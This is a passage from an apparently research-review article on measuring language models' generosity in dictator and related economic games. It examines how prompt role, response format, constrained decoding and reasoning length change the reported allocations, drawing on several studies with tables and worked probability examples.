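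The share that models gave did not fall consistently as the stakes rose. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 replies at 20 rupees and again at 200, exactly a fifth in all 300 at 2,000, and exactly half again at 200,000. It is hard to explain this pattern by any consistent attitude to money. The model seems to give a fixed answer to each prompt.

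This is also why the study's statistical tests look more decisive than they are. The standard error of GPT-5.1's average at any one stake is at most 1.4 percentage points, but if its five stake averages count as five observations, the overall mean of 34% has a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 52%. Even that wide interval accounts only for changes in the amount at stake.

Polachek and colleagues tested two other changes in the ultimatum game. Telling the model that it already had 493 rupees reduced the estimated offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 percentage points, although prior earnings had made no significant difference to people. The second change was to repeat the prompt's opening instruction, to respond as if human, just before the request for an answer. This raised Kimi's estimated offers by 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7.

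### Player or adviser

The role a prompt gives the model can matter as much as anything else in the prompt. Cook and colleagues described the game to ten open models in three ways. The first addressed the model as the player with the money. The second described Player A and Player B in the third person, then assigned the model the role of Player A. The third made the model an adviser to Player A.

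Unusually, the recipient in this version of the game can reject the offer, but Player A then keeps the whole sum. A rejection therefore can't hurt Player A, and the selfish choice is still to offer nothing.

The table shows the estimated offer to the recipient in each role when the prompt did not ask for a reason. The size of the sum made almost no difference.

| Model | Adviser to Player A | Told to be Player A | Addressed as the player |
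|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 43.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 44.3% | 36.1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.6% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

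Llama 4 Scout gives about 45% when it plays but recommends that Player A offer about 1%. The two Mistral Small models show a similar gap. A plausible reason is that an adviser's job is to earn the client as much as possible, while a player who keeps everything looks greedy. Human professionals also face a difference between what they would do themselves and what they owe a client. If this explanation is right, the low figure reflects the model's idea of good advice and the high one its idea of good conduct, and neither is a purer measure of altruism.

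The pattern is far from general. The role barely changes how much OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 give, Phi 4 gives somewhat less when told to be Player A than it recommends as adviser, and Gemma 3 gives nothing in every case. Giving can also depend on how the prompt makes the model a player. Mistral Small 3.1 gives 16% when the prompt addresses it directly and 44% when the prompt first describes Player A and then assigns the model that role, even though the rules and the position are identical.

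The models' explanations raise a further doubt about these numbers. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 defended its minimal offer on the grounds that the recipient would probably accept something over nothing. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game but makes no difference to the player here. Such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, but they suggest that models sometimes confuse the task with the ultimatum game, so part of what looks like generosity could be an unnecessary precaution against refusal.

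In an earlier study, *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) examined what GPT-3.5 advises people to do in the dictator and ultimatum games. Its advice was altruistic and took reciprocity into account, but not strategic risk, which in the ultimatum game is the chance that the other player refuses. Llama 4 Scout's advice, by contrast, is almost purely selfish, so one can't assume that models in general advise less generosity than they practice. Five models in Polachek and colleagues' study similarly did not respond to strategic risk, offering no more when the recipient could refuse.

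The adviser's role may matter more in practice, because people ask chatbots what to offer in a negotiation or how to divide an inheritance far more often than they ask them to split $100 with a stranger. Scout's 45% as a player would be a poor guide to what it recommends in such cases.

### What newer models give

The most recent models tested in these dictator games date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. There is less evidence from 2026, and it is less direct.

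*Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* ("Neural networks are much more willing than people to help with money"; Российская газета, July 2026) reported on dictator games that researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm ran with language models. The models gave 41% to 68% more than people did. The article puts the usual human gift at 28–30%, so this would mean allocations of roughly 39% to 50%, in line with the even splits that Einwiller and colleagues found. When the rules allowed the models to take money from the other player, they did so 29% less often than people. The article doesn't name the models, so the results may not apply to the newest ones. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, warned against reading the results as altruism in the human sense, because the models reproduce forms of behavior and justification from their training texts.

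Cassel and colleagues tested models from 2026, though not with a dictator game. They placed Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings where a model works alongside other AI systems and can act with or without consideration for them. Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration and was, for example, the most likely to support another AI agent that expressed distress. Kimi K3 generally ranked second. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favored models from their own family over other models.

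This makes the recipient's identity another condition that a dictator-game prompt should state, as Johnson and Obradovich's results with text-davinci-003 had already suggested.

### One model, two very different levels

Reported levels of giving can differ widely even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that several of these researchers tested, gave essentially nothing in Polachek and colleagues' study, at every stake and at both levels of wealth. Li and Shirado, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), report an allocation of 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

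The gap is about as large as the average human gift. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that R1 is purely selfish, although in the second it gives almost exactly what people give.

The most obvious difference is the advice in Polachek and colleagues' prompt to offer the minimum. They printed two samples of the reasoning R1 wrote before answering in the ultimatum game, and one refers to this advice repeatedly. In it, R1 writes that "the instructions are pushing towards the rational choice", sets this against the request to respond as a human, and goes back and forth between 1 rupee and as many as 10 before settling on 5 out of 20. R1 could weigh the advice against the risk of a refusal in the ultimatum game. There was no such risk in the dictator game, and R1 followed the advice almost without exception.

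That explanation is likely but unproven, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Polachek and colleagues called the player a "proposer", paid in imaginary rupees and described the model as a human participant. To show that the advice is responsible, someone would have to run R1 on the same prompt with and without those sentences.

There is no reason to treat either of the two figures as the true level, because every wording has some influence. A prompt that recommends selfishness is clearly a poor way to find out what a model does by default, but "Distribute between you and a participant" also suggests sharing, while an instruction to earn as much as possible suggests the opposite.

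Whether one model appears more altruistic than another can also depend on the prompt. In Polachek and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 gave more than Kimi K1.5 when the stake was 20 rupees (46% against 25%) but less when it was 2,000 (13% against 31%), with no other change to the prompt. Phi 4 and Llama 4 Scout differ by about 51 percentage points as advisers but give almost the same amount when told to be Player A.

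A single reported level, such as "this model gives 40%", describes one model's answer to one set of instructions. It can be useful for comparing models on that prompt or checking whether an update has changed a model's behavior. A general claim about a model needs an average over many wordings, roles and amounts, along with the spread of the answers. Two studies show that DeepSeek-R1's answers range at least from 0% to 27.6%.

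## Does the response format change the allocation?

The response format often changes what a model chooses. In the most direct test, four models played several economic games twice, once naming any amount and once choosing from a list. The list significantly changed the average answer in 11 of 20 comparisons. The size of the effect on dictator-game gifts is less clear.

### Six ways to answer

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, groups response formats by how a fixed answer is obtained. The researcher can read the probabilities of the options, restrict the model to them, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. Dictator games mostly use six formats.

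| Format | Example of a reply | How it can alter the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "I'd split it evenly, so $50 each." | The model can explain or hedge, and whatever reads the reply can pick out the wrong number |
| Bare integer | 50 | Leaves no room for an explanation or a refusal |
| JSON | {"kept": 50, "given": 50} | The labels become part of the text that the model continues |
| List of amounts | 45, chosen from 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100 | Removes the amounts in between, and the listed numbers may act as anchors |
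| Three options | B, where B is an equal split | Offers an easy compromise, and the order of the options may matter |
| Two options | A | Removes the compromise, so the result depends on which two splits are on offer |

Researchers usually use a language model to extract the choice from a free-text reply. Einwiller and colleagues had each model read its own replies. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to read the replies of all their models and dropped any reply that contained no valid choice. A single reader can still make mistakes, but it is the same for every model.

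Even asking for a whole number can rule out an equal split. Tak and colleagues had models give away whole dollars from sums of $5 to $15, and six of those eleven sums are odd. With $5, a model that aims for half has to give $2 or $3, which is 40% or 60%. With $15, the nearest choices are 47% and 53%. The percentage a model gives could therefore change with the stakes because of rounding alone.

Models also favor some numbers over others when no money is involved. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models for a random whole number and calculated the probability of every possible answer. Models trained to follow instructions almost never chose the lowest or highest number in the range, and they chose multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as they would have if every number were equally likely. If the same pattern held in the dictator game, gifts of $0, $50 and $100 would be rare.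 But most gifts in Ma's experiments were nothing or exactly half, so a general preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain why models so often write "50".

### Naming an amount or choosing from a list

In a July 2025 paper, Shu Wang, Zijun Yao, Shuhuai Zhang, Gai and their colleagues directly tested whether the response format changes the allocation. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B play the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, and a risk game. In the risk game, the player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a dollar for each, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Each model played both roles in the ultimatum game, so it made five decisions, giving 20 combinations of model and decision. The researchers collected 100 valid answers for each combination in each format.

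The open version of the dictator game asks how the model would like to divide $100 and tells it to put the amount it gives in double square brackets. The other version is the same except that it adds a list of 21 permitted gifts, from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. In the public goods game, the options run from $0 to $20 in steps of $1, so the list doesn't exclude any whole-dollar amount.

To summarize the results, Gai et al. define a sensitivity score:

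λ = (number of comparisons with p < 0.05) / (models × decisions × variations)

Each comparison is a t-test between the answers under the original prompt and the answers under a changed one, corrected for the number of tests. The list is a single variation, so it has 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 results. It changed 11 of them, a score of 55%. The 14 personas the researchers tried, such as an elderly assistant or a mathematician, changed 100 of 280 results, a score of 35.7%. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.084), so there is only weak evidence that the format matters more than the persona. The 55% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77% even if the 20 results were independent.

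The score counts significant changes but doesn't measure their size. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 runs of the open dictator game. Suppose the list had led it to give $45 in ten of the runs. Its average gift would have fallen by only 50 cents, but with so little variation the p-value would be about 0.001, and the change would count toward the score. Now suppose another model's gifts have a standard deviation of $22 and its average falls by $5. That change is ten times as large, but the p-value would be about 0.11, so it would not count. A high score can therefore reflect very repetitive answers rather than large effects of the format. Running each prompt 1,000 times instead of 100 would also tend to raise the score without any change in the models' behavior.

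Gai et al. plot the change in each model's average gift in the dictator game but don't list the values. They report that with open answers, the starting point for the comparison, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave significantly more than people did.

Both prompts are printed in full, which helps narrow down the possible causes of any change. Rounding every gift to the nearest $5 can change the average by at most $2.50, and it can't change GPT-4o's at all, because $50 is on the list. Any larger shift would have to be a reaction to the list itself. One possibility is anchoring, in which the model's answer shifts towards the numbers it is shown. The open version also contains an anchor, since both prompts include an example in which the player keeps $60 and gives $40. A researcher could test whether the list has this effect by shortening it to run from $0 to $50. A model that tends towards the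 middle of a list would then give about $25, while one that splits the money equally would still give $50.

In a separate experiment, Gai et al. tested whether the response format affects how consistent a model's giving is. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between itself and another person, and the value of a point to each of them changed between rounds. A consistency score of 1 means that all 25 choices fit a single stable ranking of outcomes.

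| Model | Open answer | List of 21 options | All 25 decisions in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

The list made the two small models significantly less consistent but not the two large ones. The large models chose from the same 21 options and still scored above 0.99, so the coarseness of the list can't fully explain the small models' drop. Asking for all the decisions at once reduced the small models' consistency more than the list did.

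### What a middle option hides

When models choose from only a few options, their allocations depend heavily on whether one of the options is an equal split. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), every model chose the "balanced" option every time, so Andric removed it from the main experiment.

A middle option can hide a difference between models. For example, if two models can each keep $100, split it equally or give it all away, both might nearly always split it but differ in what they do the rest of the time.

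| | Keeps all | Splits equally | Gives all | Average gift | Average gift without the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.6% | 98% | 0.4% | $49.40 | $20 |
| Model B | 0.4% | 98% | 1.6% | $50.60 | $80 |

Model A and Model B look the same when the equal split is an option, and at temperature 0 their choices are identical because both always pick it. Without the equal split, Model A gives everything away in 20% of runs and Model B in 80%. These figures assume that removing the equal split doesn't change the odds between the other two options, which may be wrong. List's experiments showed that adding an option can change how people choose among the others, and models may react the same way.

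The two-option version reveals a real difference between Models A and B, but one that would rarely show in use. People dividing money can usually split it equally, and when that option is available the two models behave almost identically. A researcher who wants to predict such decisions should therefore include the equal split. Removing it is useful for ranking models that would otherwise tie.

A two-option score also depends on which splits the researcher offers. Suppose a model always chooses an equal split when one is offered. If the choice is between keeping all of $10 and splitting it $5 each, the model scores 100%, even though it gives away 50% of the money. If the choice is between keeping everything and giving everything, neither option is equal, and the same model could get any score. Scores from two-option questions and allocations from open ones are therefore not on the same scale,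 even though both run from 0 to 1.

The more generous option is not always the more equal one. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses six two-option dictator games that Charness and Rabin ran with people and published in 2002. In one, "Left" pays the recipient 400 and the dictator 600, while "Right" pays the recipient 700 and the dictator 300. A selfish dictator would choose Left for the higher payoff, and an inequality-averse one would choose it for the smaller gap, 200 instead of 400. A model that chooses Left could have either motive, and researchers would need further games with different payoffs to distinguish them.

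### Option order and first tokens

A model may favor whichever option comes first, or the letter "A", regardless of the option's content. Researchers usually deal with this by randomizing the order, as Andric did. This stops the bias from favoring generosity or selfishness on average, but it can also make the bias look like a moderate preference. A model that always picks the first option would make the generous choice in about half of its runs, as would a model with no such bias that is evenly split between generosity and selfishness. Reporting the results for each order separately would distinguish the two cases.

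Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested how stable models' answers are when the options appear in the original or reverse order, and either in full or with index labels such as letters. They had ten open models answer political surveys in the role of particular voters, using eight response methods and producing 32 million answers. They measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

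| Response method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| One option, written in JSON | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

First-token probabilities were the least stable of these three methods, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against using them. They studied surveys of simulated voters' beliefs rather than dictator games, but first-token probabilities would have the same problem in a dictator game with lettered options. A researcher who uses them would need to check that the result holds when the options are reordered.

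The first token may also differ from the answer the model would go on to write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C. Ahnert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that the most likely first token often does not match the written answer to survey questions.

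When the model answers with a bare number, the first token is enough only if each possible gift is a single token. To handle longer numbers, Ansari multiplies the probability of writing a number by the probability of stopping straight after it, which distinguishes "5" from "50". The sum of these products over all the valid numbers is the probability that the model gives a bare number at all. For numbers from 1 to 30, this total ranged from 21% to nearly 100% among the instruction-trained models and prompts that Ansari kept for analysis, and it was far lower for some of those left out. It was close to zero for the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B in its default mode, so Ansari switched the reasoning off.

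### JSON and forced formats

A researcher can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the others. The reply is then always valid, but the probabilities of the permitted answers may change.

This happens because, as *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) explains, the software blocks tokens one at a time and doesn't look ahead. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and, without restrictions, would give $100 in 40% of runs, $10 in 10% and $50 in 50%. The researcher permits only $10 and $50 but doesn't mention this in the prompt. Half the runs still start with "1", and most of those would have continued to "100". After "10", the software blocks the last zero, and the program records a gift of $10. Gifts of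 $10 and $50 now each make up half the answers, for an average of $30. If the researcher had let the model answer freely and kept only the permitted answers, $50 would have been five times as common as $10, and the average would have been $43.33. The average of all the unrestricted answers would have been $66.

"Intending" is shorthand here for what the model would probably have written next. Listing the permitted amounts in the prompt should make such cases rarer, because the limits can then affect the model's answer from the start.

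Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Ahnert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which format instructions made models worse at mathematical reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that, with the same prompt and expected format, enforcing the format through constrained decoding consistently outperformed unconstrained decoding, partly because it ruled out invalid answers. But these comparisons rely on questions with correct answers, which a dictator game doesn't have, so higher accuracy elsewhere can't show that a forced format leaves the allocation unchanged.

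The labels in JSON can also influence the answer, because the model processes each label before it generates the value. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed one label from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, and kept the prompt, structure and software the same. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 61% to 48%.

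Le's longer label was an explicit instruction, so a short one would probably have less effect. Still, a model could give a different amount when the label is "donation" than when it is "amount_transferred". An experimenter could test this by running the same dictator game with each label and changing nothing else.

### When two questions about one preference disagree

The response format might matter less if a model had a firm preference that each format measured with some error. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for prices. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a short description of a customer's priorities and had them estimate what that customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

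They asked for the most the customer would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. The answers to the two questions should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for a hotel room priced at $200, and up to $450 for one priced at $400. The first room is worth $100 more to the customer than its price and the second only $50 more, so the model should answer that the second room's price would have to fall by $50.

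Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and made 48 such comparisons per model. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most consistent model, and in 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two questions clearly favored different items. Parsing errors can't explain this, since all but one of the 27,000 replies contained a usable number.

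These models were judging for someone else, and both questions asked for a number, so the study doesn't compare open answers with listed options. It does show that two reasonable questions about the same preference can produce different answers, and not only in dictator games or in small or old models. Asking each question more often makes its average more precise but doesn't remove the difference between the averages.

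A related mismatch appears when a model describes a range of answers instead of giving one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model playing the same persona gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions in an opinion survey. When they asked the model to describe how people's answers would be distributed, the error against real survey data fell by more than half. That format could help researchers predict what people give in dictator games, but it would not measure the model's own allocation, because a model can predict that many people give nothing and still write "50" itself.

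### Which format to use

Gai et al. end with seven recommendations for economic experiments on language models:

1. Use the model's default temperature and fix the random seed, the number that makes the sampling repeatable.
2. Don't assign a persona unless the research question requires one.
3. Describe payment as experiments on people usually do, so that the results are comparable.
4. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
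5. Ask a series of questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, not all in one prompt.
6. Let the model give an open-ended answer whenever feasible.
7. Report the share of invalid answers.

Studies vary widely in which response format they use and whether they report invalid answers. Of the 12 published studies that Gai et al. reviewed, two used only open answers, one used only listed options and nine used both. Only four reported how many answers were invalid. The share of invalid answers can depend on the token limit as much as on the model. In a pilot by Ford and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B gave a usable number in 68% of replies with a limit of 400 tokens and in all replies with a limit of 2,000.

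Gai et al. prefer open answers for two reasons. First, a list may resemble tests in the model's training data or make the purpose of the experiment easier to infer. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Second, lists made giving less consistent, though only in the two small models. The 11 changed results aren't evidence for either format, because a difference between formats can't show which one distorted the answer.

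For the dictator game, the advice is still mostly right. An open answer allows every possible gift, doesn't suggest 21 particular numbers and is closer to what people did in the experiments that Engel pooled. Its main weakness is that so many models answer "50", which makes them hard to tell apart. An open format can still restrict answers. Gai et al.'s required a single number in brackets and came with an example, and their fourth recommendation is to include examples in other experiments too. In a task as simple as dividing $100, leaving the example out or varying its numbers would be safer.

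A researcher who wants to know how much a model gives should ask for an amount and check the result against at least one other format. To rank models that all split equally, she can add two-option questions with several pairs of splits, each shown in both orders. She should report those scores separately, because averaging them with the allocations would mix two scales.

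## Does writing more before answering change the allocation?

Writing before answering can change how much a model gives, but the content of the text seems to matter more than its length. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41% of its points with extended thinking off and 32% with it on. But when Cook and colleagues asked ten open models for a reason along with the number, offers rose by only about half a percentage point on average. Nobody appears to have published a dictator-game experiment that varies only the length of the text.

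### Four things called length

A study of "length" may change any of four things, and only two of them put extra reasoning in front of the number.

| What the researcher changes | Extra text before the number? | How it can change the recorded allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on output tokens | No | Some replies stop before they reach a number |
| Explanation requested before the answer | Yes, visible | The number depends on the explanation |
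| Explanation requested after the answer | No | Only the request itself can affect the number |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, often out of the user's sight | The number depends on the reasoning |

A cap on output tokens stops a reply at a set length. Unless the prompt mentions the cap, it doesn't change the probabilities the model computes, but it can still distort the results. Suppose a model's replies run to about 300 tokens when it splits the money equally and about 600 when it keeps everything. With a cap of 400, only the equal splits finish, and a researcher who drops the unfinished replies will overstate how much the model gives. A program may also record $50 as the allocation from an unfinished reply such as "I could give $50, but". The problem does arise in practice, as in Ford and colleagues' pilot, where many replies were unusable at a low token limit.

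Some reasoning models also have an effort setting, meant to control how much they reason. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that on arithmetic problems, the average number of reasoning tokens was about the same at the low and high settings. The setting made more difference on logic problems, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. It seems to work as an upper limit that the model often doesn't reach. A researcher who compares low and high effort may therefore be comparing texts of nearly the same length, and has to count the tokens to find out.

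### Why the order matters

Each token depends on the text before it, so a model that reasons first computes the number from the prompt and the reasoning together. The probability that it gives an amount a is then

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

where r is a possible reasoning text, P(r) is the chance that the model writes that text, and P(a | r) is the chance that it gives a once it has written it. The sum runs over every text the model might write.

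Suppose a model with $100 writes one of two kinds of reasoning and then gives either $50 or nothing.

| Reasoning | Chance of writing it | Then gives $50 | Then gives $0 | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even split is fair | 60% | 90% | 10% | $45 |
| Giving brings no benefit | 40% | 25% | 75% | $12.50 |

The chance of a $50 gift is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64, so the average gift is $32. If the same model must answer with only a number, it might give $50 in 95% of runs, for an average of $47.50. The two averages can differ because the model computes the number-only answer without either argument in its context.

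If a researcher gets the model to write twice as much, but the texts contain the same arguments equally often and lead to the same choices, the average stays at $32. If the lengths stay the same but only 40% of the texts contain an argument for fairness, the average drops to $25.50. Length can matter indirectly, because a longer text has room for an argument that would otherwise be left out. It might also matter directly, since every extra token involves another round of computation that later tokens can use.

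An explanation that comes after the number can't change the allocation, because the software has already drawn the number and the explanation depends on it. The request for an explanation might still change it, because the request is in the prompt from the start. A model told to justify its choice might give more, as a person might. Asking for the number first also doesn't prevent a reasoning model from reasoning in hidden text beforehand.

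### Intuitive giving in people

Li and Shirado took their hypothesis from a study of people. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they have time to reflect.

The evidence from Rand and colleagues is disputed. Experimenters set time limits to encourage intuitive choices, but some participants miss them, and Rand and colleagues excluded those who did. Capraro describes the critics' objection: slow participants may differ from fast ones, so excluding them can create a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with intuition. Discarding model replies that hit a token cap can bias a comparison in the same way.

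Capraro describes other weaknesses. Participants can start deliberating while they read the instructions, before the clock starts, and a typical limit of five to ten seconds may leave time to deliberate anyway. Some later experimenters kept late answers in the analysis. Others let participants practise answering quickly, or charged them for every second they spent on the decision screen. Another technique is to tell participants to rely on intuition or reason, but this invites them to guess which choice counts as intuitive.

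Capraro also distinguishes cooperation, as in a public goods game, from altruism, as in a dictator game. Even a firm finding that people cooperate intuitively would not show whether they give intuitively in a dictator game. Research on models has the same gap.

### Less cooperation and smaller gifts

In Li and Shirado's first experiment, GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in a group of four. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them all to a pot that the experimenters doubled. Contributing left a player 50 points worse off but gave the group as a whole 100 more points.

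Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without extra steps. When they had it write a set number of reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. In a separate test, they had the model answer, reflect on its response and consider the outcomes, then answer again. Its cooperation rate fell by 57.7%.

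Li and Shirado next compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, using 100 trials per model and game. In their dictator game, the model starts with 100 points and its partner with none, and the model must say how many it will give. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give the other 100 points, which the experimenters double. The arrows in the table point from the ordinary model to the reasoning model.

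| Models | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

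The reasoning models gave significantly less in all four dictator-game comparisons. "Calculated greed" overstates this result, because a greedy dictator would give nothing and even the least generous reasoning model gave more than a quarter of its points.

The models also differed in how much their gifts varied across trials. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials and apparently split the points evenly in the rest, as GPT-4o did in 99% of trials. o1's mean gift of 42% and standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points are what 84 equal splits and 16 gifts of zero would produce. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on had standard deviations of only about 4 and 5 points, so most of their gifts were close to their averages of 28% and 32%.

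Those two averages are close to the human average in Engel's meta-study. Perhaps, while reasoning, the models recalled how people usually play the game and chose a similar amount. Some models in Cook and colleagues' study referred to bargaining research when explaining their offers. If so, reasoning made R1 and Claude more conventional rather than more selfish. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by reading the reasoning texts and by disguising the game.

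Li and Shirado's other games also gave mixed results. o1 paid to punish someone who had taken another player's points in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. In the ultimatum game, however, R1's minimum acceptable offer was 22%, compared with 10% for V3. In repeated public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

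### What else changed

The step experiment is Li and Shirado's most direct test of longer reasoning, but it wasn't a dictator game. The model could only contribute everything or nothing, so a small change in its leaning could flip its choice. In a dictator game, a small change could instead lower the amount given from 50 points to 40.

Adding steps also changed more than the length of the reply. Li and Shirado used JSON to control the number of steps and plain text elsewhere, and a change of response format can alter a model's choices by itself. They also repeated the request whenever the model wrote the wrong number of steps. GPT-4o generated the steps, and in one five-step example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The public goods prompt never told the model to look after its own interests, but writing that step could lead it to keep its points.

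The timing of the drop is also hard to explain by length alone. Most of the drop had happened by five or six steps, and going on to 15 made little further difference. A few steps may have been enough to introduce the argument for keeping the points, with more text adding nothing new. A direct effect of length that levels off early could also produce this pattern.

In the reflection test, asking the model to reconsider may suggest that its first answer was wrong, and "consider the outcomes" directs attention to the payoffs. Li and Shirado could have separated these influences by having the model answer a second time without an instruction to reflect.

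The models being compared also differ in training. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share much of their data and algorithms because their developers released them close together. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December, and OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason. o1 took about 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o about 2, so o1 did more before it answered. The extra work may not have caused o1's smaller gifts, though, since its training might have lowered them anyway.

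Only the Claude comparison tests the same model with thinking off and on, so its drop of 8.9 percentage points is the study's best evidence that reasoning reduces giving. However, the comparison uses only one wording of the game. The study also limited Claude's reasoning to 6,144 tokens but did not otherwise control its length or content, so the comparison shows their combined effect.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones in public goods games, and looked at what the models wrote. Models that became more cooperative over time were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than models that became less cooperative. This fits the view that what a model writes affects its choice, though a model might also write arguments to suit a choice it was already likely to make.

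### Asking for a reason

Cook and colleagues' data allow a cleaner comparison for the dictator game. Both prompts asked for JSON, but one asked only for an "action", the share to offer, while the other also asked for a "rationale" containing the model's reasoning. The second prompt listed the rationale first, so a model that followed the order would write its reasons before the number.

Cook and colleagues estimated the effect of the request from 120 answers per model, adjusting for the size of the sum and whether the model was a player or an adviser. The table gives the change in the share offered to the recipient, with an approximate 95% confidence interval calculated from their standard errors.

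| Model | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +6.4 | 4.0 to 8.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | +3.1 | −0.2 to 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +1.2 | −1.3 to 3.7 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Phi 4 | +0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | +0.3 | −2.6 to 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | Gave nothing in every case |
| Mistral v0.3 | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −2.1 | −4.8 to 0.6 |
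| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.9 | −7.0 to −0.8 |

Only two of the ten changes are statistically significant, one positive and one negative. If writing reasons generally made models greedier, most of these numbers would be negative.

But each figure is an average over three roles and can hide a larger effect in one of them. Llama 4 Maverick offered only about 1.5% as an adviser or when told to be Player A, so its offers in those roles could hardly fall by 3.9 points. If those offers stayed near zero whether or not the model gave a reason, the whole change came from the version that addressed the model as the player, where the offer would have fallen by about 12 points. That is a larger drop than Li and Shirado found for Claude.

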